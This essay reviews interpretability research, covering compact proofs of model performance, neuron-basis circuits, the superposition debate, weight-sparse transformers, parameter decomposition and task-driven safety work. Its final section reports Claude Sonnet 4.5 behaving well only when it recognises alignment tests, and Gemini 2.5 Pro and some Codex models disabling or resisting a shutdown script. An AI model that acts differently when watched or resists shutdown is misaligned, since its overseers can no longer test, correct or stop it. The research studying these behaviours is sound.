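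Suppose a student measures how far a stone has fallen at a thousand different times. The table is accurate, but the rule that distance grows with the square of the time replaces it with one line and also covers times that nobody measured. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which applies the philosophy of science to interpretability, argues that good explanations compress observations in this way, by exploiting regularities in the data. If this is right, a researcher who accepts thirty million latents as an explanation has given up on the original goal.

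This view needs a measure of compression that people can't cheat by leaving things out. In a forum comment collected in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, suggests defining an explanation of a network's behaviour on a dataset as a formal proof, and reports that description length measures a proof's size well. ARC helped fund the project that tried out this definition.

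### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove statements such as "this model answers at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs correctly" in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program, called a verifier, reads the model's weights and calculates a number. The argument, which the team writes once by hand, shows that for any weights this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Since the argument is short compared with the calculation, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs.

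A verifier saves work by skipping the parts of the model that an interpretation treats as unimportant. It must then assume that those parts take their worst-case values, so a wrong interpretation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The length of a proof measures how much work it takes to check. Gross said in episode 40 of the podcast *AXRP* (Filan 2025) that the time people spend studying a network doesn't count toward this length, and neither would the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder. A compact proof may therefore be very hard to find. The compression view sets a standard for explanations, but it doesn't make short ones easier to find.

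### Sixteen million inputs

The team chose models about as simple as a transformer can be, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The team trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. On average, the models answered 99.92 per cent of all inputs correctly.

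With lists this short, a verifier can run the model on every input. This takes about 141 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy, but nobody learns how the model works. Each extra number in the list multiplies the work by more than 64.

To find shorter proofs, the team first worked out what the models do. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each number gets on average about 3.4 times the weight of the number one less than it. In the list 5, 12, 19, 20, the 20 gets a little over three-quarters of the total weight. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

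Because the head combines the four positions by a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers never hurts the model more than copies of the most distracting one. Take a list whose largest number is 40 and whose last number is 12. If the model is right when the other two numbers are both 10 and when they are both 25, in every order, it is also right when they are 10 and 25. So the verifier only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is, so the team calls this the cubic proof.

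The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. It also works for longer lists. For models that find the largest of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much compute as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

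### What the shorter proofs gave up

The team designed 102 proof strategies. For its compute to grow more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size, a verifier has to treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, so it needs more of the interpretation. The table shows five of the strategies, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
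|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without regrouping | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² (4.2 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The guarantee is only 70 per cent, although the model is nearly always right. But without any understanding of the model, a verifier could guarantee that much only by running it on 70 per cent of the inputs, which would take tens of millions of times as many operations.

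The two sub-cubic rows show that a better idea can strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a verifier is computing the smallest possible value of y + (−y), where y lies between 0 and 10. If it takes the worst case of each term separately, it gets 0 + (−10) = −10, because this treats y as 0 in the first term and 10 in the second. If it first regroups the terms that depend on y, it gets 0, the correct answer. A similar regrouping raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

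The low-rank proof uses a regularity in the attention head. The head's scores for every pair of numbers fill a 64-by-64 table with 4,096 entries. In these models, the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and 128 numbers are enough to write it down.

Unexplained dimensionality is the team's measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers someone would still have to observe if the proof's structural assumptions were correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the model consists of separate paths. Three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 tables then describe it completely, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

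Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. But some of the correlation is built in, because a verifier with more numbers to check has more arithmetic to do. Comparing models gives more independent evidence. Among sub-cubic proofs that treat attention as a single pattern, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention was closer to a single pattern. These proofs were about equally long, so the difference came from how faithful the interpretation was to each model.

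The shortest proofs overestimated the combined effect of small errors that the interpretation didn't explain. Suppose a hundred errors of size 0.1 add up at one step of a calculation. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. Without information about how the errors combine, a verifier has to assume that they all have the same sign, which gives 10. If this tenfold overestimate compounds over three steps, the final estimate is a thousand times too large.

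The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated the product by one pattern, the error was small. Approximating each matrix separately saved the verifier work, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. This is a serious problem for the compression view, since a network may behave well partly because of many small cancellations that nobody can summarise.

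The team suggests replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses how compact proofs relate to ARC's own work. Gross is also advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, though a proof about a retrained network does not apply to the original.

### Beyond the toy task

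Larger transformers also contain MLPs, which are harder to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied models trained on clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2). They aimed for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the MLP. Proof length can't grow more slowly than that, because a verifier has to read every weight. They found that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one strip.

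Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, applied compact proofs to a related family of mathematical tasks. Two earlier teams had each published a plausible explanation of the same model, but the explanations contradicted each other. Proofs offer a way to compare such explanations, since the better one should give a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. Gross told Filan that the tedious part, bounding the gap between an idealised model and the real one, was the same here as in the other two tasks. That part may therefore carry over to other networks, even if each new task needs its own insight.

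In early 2025 Gross's team began working on language models with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The plan is to treat the crosscoder as if it were the model and then bound the error. To avoid repeating the calculation for every piece of text, the verifier would send each latent through the network separately and check how much the two latents in each pair interfere with each other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, so a dictionary of 30 million latents would have about 450 trillion pairs.

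Gross expected that the resulting guarantees would almost certainly be worthless unless the dictionary had nearly as many latents as the dataset had examples. The team therefore planned to use the interference measurements to identify where a model needs more study. By this standard, a large dictionary is a useful starting point, but it doesn't yet compress the model's behaviour enough to explain it.

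### The Toyota Corolla

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, contains a different complaint about long lists. Bushnaq does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a seventeenth-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar lacks the idea of a combustion engine, and a description of every plate and cable in the car would not supply it. Bushnaq therefore thinks it is premature to argue about how long and how accurate the description should be.

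Bushnaq wants the equivalent of the engine principle, a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand instead of training it. A shorter list would not be enough, because someone could halve the Corolla's parts list by grouping identical bolts and still have no idea why the car moves.

One of the compact proofs researchers replied that Bushnaq should compare an explanation's length with the full record of every calculation the network performs on all its training data, not with a list of the network's weights. An explanation that is long in absolute terms may still be far shorter than that record.

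The models that find the largest of four numbers show how much the baseline matters. Each has 8,320 weights, so the cubic proof, at 34 million operations, is about four thousand times longer than a list of the weights. But it is about four million times shorter than the record of running the model on every input. Gross applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders. A wide dictionary makes the description of the network longer, but if only a few latents are active at a time, it can shorten the account of what happens on each input. (Sparsity alone is a poor guide to total length, because optimising for it naively favours extremely wide dictionaries, as *Interpretability as Compression* points out.)

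The reply also discusses the car. A scholar who already knew that a spark can form between two pieces of metal, and that petrol ignites and expands, could follow a frame-by-frame description of the moving car and would eventually accept that such motion is possible. The only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole explanation in mind at once. According to the reply, we already have the building blocks for neural networks, which are ordinary arithmetic operations.

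This part of the reply is less convincing. Knowing that petrol ignites and expands is most of what Bushnaq meant by understanding combustion, so the reply gives the scholar the missing principle at the start. Arithmetic doesn't play the same role for a language model, because researchers all understand multiplication and are still puzzled that so much of it produces conversation.

Other commenters doubted that the sketch exists. One thought language models might have no key internal mechanisms, and that the only illuminating account might be tremendously complex. Several suspected that the models are mostly large collections of rules of thumb. They discussed testing this on TinyStories models, which have only a few layers and write simple children's stories. One commenter guessed that a complete translation of such a model into code would take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. If a model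 that writes children's stories needs that much code, Bushnaq may be asking for something that GPT-4 doesn't have.

### Simplicity and unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state more exactly what an explanation gains by being simple. They call a property of explanations a virtue if it is a reliable sign of truth, and they distinguish three measures of simplicity:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
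- Conciseness is its description length in bits.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

These measures can rank explanations differently. A thousand latents that each respond to one year, from 1001 to 2000, score badly on parsimony, though a one-line program can generate their labels. An explanation with a single entity called "the language module" scores well on parsimony, even if the module contains a billion weights. Complexity is a sensible measure in both cases, but no algorithm can calculate it for every explanation, so researchers have to estimate it.

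Even a short explanation may treat each observation separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add unification, which measures how much an explanation ties different observations together. For observations x₁ to xₙ, it is the average of log[P(x₁, …, xₙ) / (P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ))], with all probabilities calculated assuming the explanation is true.

Suppose a model answers two questions, and each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If separate mechanisms produce the answers, both are right with probability ¼, which is ½ × ½. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the individual probabilities is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so there is no unification. If one shared mechanism makes the answers either both right or both wrong, each of those outcomes has probability ½. The ratio is then 2, which gives one bit of unification.

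A catalogue that labels each latent separately provides little unification, because a researcher who confirms one label learns almost nothing about the next. Lindsey and colleagues found more unification when they replaced Texas latents with California latents and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This suggests that the same mechanism names state capitals in both prompts.

The framework allows long explanations. It scores an explanation E by log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) is the complexity of E and both terms are measured in bits. An extra part that adds 20 bits of complexity is worth including only if it makes the observed behaviour more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. A circuit with five hundred parts is acceptable if each part raises the probability enough to outweigh the complexity it adds.

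Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis, clustering and compact proofs, and concluded that current methods often neglect simplicity and unification. They found compact proofs promising because these account for many of the explanatory virtues. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs, so this is an insider's assessment. In the original study, the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the models.

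The framework also assumes that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. This assumption has worked well in physics. But if language models are large collections of rules of thumb, a preference for short explanations would lead researchers towards accounts that leave out much of what the model does.

### Compressing the list afterwards

Researchers who build large dictionaries can accept that understanding requires compression and still argue that compression should come second, because they need a description before they can shorten it. The work on finding the largest number followed this order. The team first interpreted a model with standard tools, then used what it had learned to write shorter proofs. The crosscoder project also begins with a dictionary that a computer found.

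This answer is reasonable, but "later" has no deadline, so defenders of this answer should specify in advance what would count as failure. One sign of failure would be that the total length of the explanations grows in proportion to the number of prompts. A hundred attribution graphs with 55 nodes each have 5,500 nodes in total. If the model reuses its mechanisms, researchers should need far fewer new parts to explain the second fifty prompts than the first fifty. Needing just as many would mean that they are recording the model's behaviour one case at a time.

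Another test is whether a condensed attribution graph predicts what happens on prompts that researchers didn't use to make it, including when they intervene on the model. If it matches only the original prompts, the grouping has made the graph easier to read without finding a regularity. Proofs could supply a third test. If better crosscoders still gave useful guarantees only when they had about as many latents as the dataset had examples, the dictionary would do little more than restate the data.

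Failing these tests would not prove that there is no short explanation, because the search may have missed one. It also would not show whether the model is irreducibly complicated or whether latents are the wrong parts for building a simpler explanation.

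## The case for different parts: long explanations come from badly chosen units

The length of a description depends partly on the units its author chooses. One third is 0.333… in decimal but 0.1 in base three. Some researchers think explanations of neural networks are long for a similar reason. They suspect that the model is simpler than it looks and that the usual way of dividing it into parts is a poor one.

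If long explanations come from badly chosen units, researchers can partly avoid having to choose between short explanations and ones they can find. With well-chosen units, each behaviour would depend on only a few of them, and a quick ranking would pick those out. The theorems about small circuits would still hold, but trained networks would rarely be as bad as the worst case.

Some of these researchers want to go back to the neurons that every model already has. Others train new models with very few connections, or split up a model's weights instead of its activations.

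### Neurons measured before they mix

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed hard to read. Comparisons of circuit size also favored SAEs, since circuits made of latents were far smaller than circuits made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that much of this difference came from where earlier studies had measured the neurons.

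An MLP in a transformer first computes the activations of a wide row of neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a narrower set of numbers that all the layers share. Earlier studies had counted the MLP's outputs. Each output mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, so one important neuron looks like thousands of slightly important outputs. Counting the activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

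The team tested this on subject-verb agreement, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

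The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so removing them one at a time would be slow. Arora and colleagues instead used an attribution method called RelP. It freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for the given sentence, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how much each number affects the result, then gives a gradient for every neuron. A neuron's score is its gradient times the difference between its activations on the two sentences. For example, a neuron with activation 3 on "parents", 1 on "parent" and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. Integrated gradients, the older method in the comparison, needed ten backward passes and gave noisier scores.

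The team kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the rest to their average values and ran the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. SAE latents gave circuits of about the same size. Neurons are the model's own parts, so using them requires no trained dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. As with attribution graphs, though, a ranking of individual scores can't show that 200 is close to the minimum.

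Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The team picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those in the Claude study. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, and suppressing any of the other groups except "state" also changed its top answer. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

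Two teams found the same steps in different models using different parts, which is good evidence that the steps are real. It is weaker evidence that neurons make explanations short, because the readable diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections to interpret, since in the grammar task the team started from the thousand highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to recover a little over 80 per cent of the model's preference.

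### A challenge to superposition

Even if neuron circuits are as short as SAE circuits, they would be useless if each neuron were an arbitrary bundle of concepts. The superposition hypothesis suggests that many neurons are. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for this hypothesis but now thinks the field misread that evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, offers an alternative reading as a working hypothesis.

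One of the founding examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata and Chris Olah saw a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across several unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the signal there for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata looked again, no later neuron turned out to recover it. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that spreads a signal across unrelated neurons and then recovers it.

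InceptionV1 was also notorious for its last layer, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. To test this, Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By Cammarata's count, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret.

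Comparing versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes gave a better test. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should mix them the most. Cammarata found that they used coarser concepts instead. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has neurons for many kinds of car. This is the best evidence in the essay, though it comes from an image classifier and from one person's interpretation of its neurons.

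*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that dictionary methods can find readable features even in a network without superposition. So the many readable features found in Claude 3 Sonnet do not show that it has superposition.

### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron can activate positively or negatively, and these two poles can do different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14.

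The new figure depends heavily on how one counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only strong activations count, and several related jobs otherwise. The automated tool also reported some unrelated jobs that did not exist. It used only the text before each activation, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often predicts "boat" as the next word. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and judged from strong activations that about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata describes the 90 per cent as a rough guide, and kept it because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number.

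Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, so the combination isn't random. But a complete description of the neuron still has to list all three patterns, and somebody who saw only the last would never guess the first. Showing that neurons are not arbitrary therefore undermines superposition more than it shortens explanations.

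In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) get a cleaner count by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on questions about password-cracking software and on questions about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Dunlap, who works at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

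They also found that facts are spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so the explanation is long even though its parts are readable.

### Smaller shares, larger numbers

Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the team kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

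Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though the team says some are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is easy because even a description as loose as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other writing. In a harder test, a model had to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Its simulations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

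In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the sparsity figures came from one model. The group measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In every family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

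| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model therefore looks the cleanest in its family by percentage, but it has the longest list of neurons. These counts cover everything required to predict a token, so they don't contradict the finding that about 200 neurons control one point of grammar. But a complete account of a large model would be very long even if every neuron had only one function.

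Goodfire's test also left alone a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when that expert's neurons are included, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete in one ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked this in Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

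In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so explanations should be tested where models do unusual things. The post suggests jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web pages may behave differently on these inputs.

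### Removing the connections

Even when the parts are easy to understand, the connections between them can be hard to understand. Suppose one neuron writes in the direction (1, 0) and a later neuron reads the direction (0.6, 0.8). The later neuron picks up 0.6 of whatever the earlier one writes, even if the two are unrelated. This does no harm if they are never active on the same text, but in the weights it looks like a real link. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that such links would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features still have to share the narrow residual stream.

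OpenAI researchers have tried to remove these links during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

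The models learned to write Python code, and the team tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, the team used gradient descent to choose which parts to keep, aiming for few errors and a small circuit, and held the other parts at their average values. At the same task performance, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar overall prediction loss.

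One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In an early layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it.
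3. The copied signal makes the model output the matching mark.

The components of this circuit have 41 connections in all, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could have found it without knowing the task.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the text so far. Longer text dilutes this average, so the team predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a mistake on new inputs captures a regularity, as the compression view requires. However, this circuit would have been harder to find without knowing what to look for, because its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

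*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights as the units of explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the effort saved in searching for a short explanation has therefore gone into training the model. They have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Each of the three circuits that the team interpreted by hand still took about a day.

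A sparse model also doesn't explain the dense model that a company has deployed. To connect the two, the team trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This shows that the two models represent some of the same things, but the dense model could still compute them differently. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the method again needs a learned dictionary to explain an ordinary model.

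In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team counts the special training as a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. When leogao (2025) announced the results in a forum post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper concedes that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits and that capable models may work in ways that can't be described simply.

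### Short circuits that the model does not use

The smaller circuits may also be partly an artefact of the search. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by another Anthropic fellow, again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. It then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

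In a more realistic task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. Many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut.

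The author replaced deleted activations with zeros because this gave shorter circuits than using averages. The author now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen the same problem there. With enough parts to delete, a search can pick deletions whose errors cancel and get almost any result with very few nodes. The commenter suspects this also affects the recent work on neurons but has not checked. Arora and colleagues score each neuron separately, so their method has less opportunity to exploit cancellations than a search over whole sets.

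### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to prevent this kind of cheating. SAEs and transcoders describe the activations that pass through a model, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights that do the computing. Bushnaq, who wanted the neural equivalent of the engine principle, is one of the researchers working on it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, or subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u, so an input x gives (v · x)u. If v is (1, 1) and u is (2, 0), the input (3, 1) gives 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0).

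Many different sums give the same matrix, so training needs further constraints to select one. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens or removes the unimportant ones, and the output must stay nearly the same whichever combination is removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones along with adversarial ones, which are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

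In the toy network with six nodes, the shortest faithful circuit was v₁ alone, but putting v₂ back without v₃ breaks it. If putting back any combination of the other nodes must be harmless, the smallest acceptable circuit is v₁ to v₅. This requirement makes the explanation five times as long, but it also rules out v₂ and v₄ as a rival explanation. Better parts and a stricter test can lengthen an explanation when the shorter one depended on cancellation.

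The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were active per token. Many had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers usually spanned several attention heads. This gives researchers a way to start studying attention patterns, which are held fixed in attribution graphs.

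When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, and accuracy stayed about the same. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is the most direct evidence that choosing different parts can stop the list of parts from growing indefinitely.

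The decomposition only roughly reproduces the original model. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. It still worked against a weak adversary that had 20 steps to improve its choices, but failed completely when the adversary had 160. For the same loss of accuracy, the decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders with their usual training, but not when the team trained both methods on the same objective.

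The explanation of each token isn't especially short either. It averages 205 subcomponents in this four-layer model, while the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model averaged 88 active latents per token. The comparison is loose because the subcomponents also cover attention, and each belongs to a single matrix, while a cross-layer latent can affect many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a version for larger models that links each piece of the weights to the activation directions it reads and writes.

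## The case for judging tools by the task

Researchers usually compare neurons, latents and subcomponents by how many of them an explanation needs and how much error it leaves. Neither number measures whether anyone can use the explanation. A fourth group prefers to measure usefulness directly. They pick a task that matters for safety, try the simplest method on it, and credit a more elaborate tool only with what it adds to that method's results.

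Two of the field's best-known teams have moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. A year later Anthropic's team, which had built the attribution graphs, also put near-term safety work first.

### A direction made from two prompts

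The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well whenever it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. The difference between the two sets is a steering vector, which researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. If the activations were (5, 2) on the first prompt and (1, 2) on the second, the vector would be (4, 0), and subtracting it would lower the first number by 4 and leave the second unchanged. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

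SAEs did not work better than this vector, although a year earlier Nanda and colleagues would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. Using the vector also did not require a detailed account of how the model recognises tests.

The rise to 8 per cent has another possible explanation. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should always check for it.

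### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda and colleagues want to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Because they can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, they choose a goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested, and then a proxy task on a current model that they can use to measure progress towards it. For this goal, one proxy task is suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

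The team's own work on SAEs had lacked such a task. For the first half of 2024, the team measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. A perfect score would have been a great result, but nobody knew how much a small improvement mattered. The team now thinks it learned little in those months about whether SAEs were useful.

A proxy task can still test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives its users, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, then make the change to check the prediction.

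The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism: starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and trying more complicated ones only when these fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and the team stopped investigating. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation does not apply to every model.

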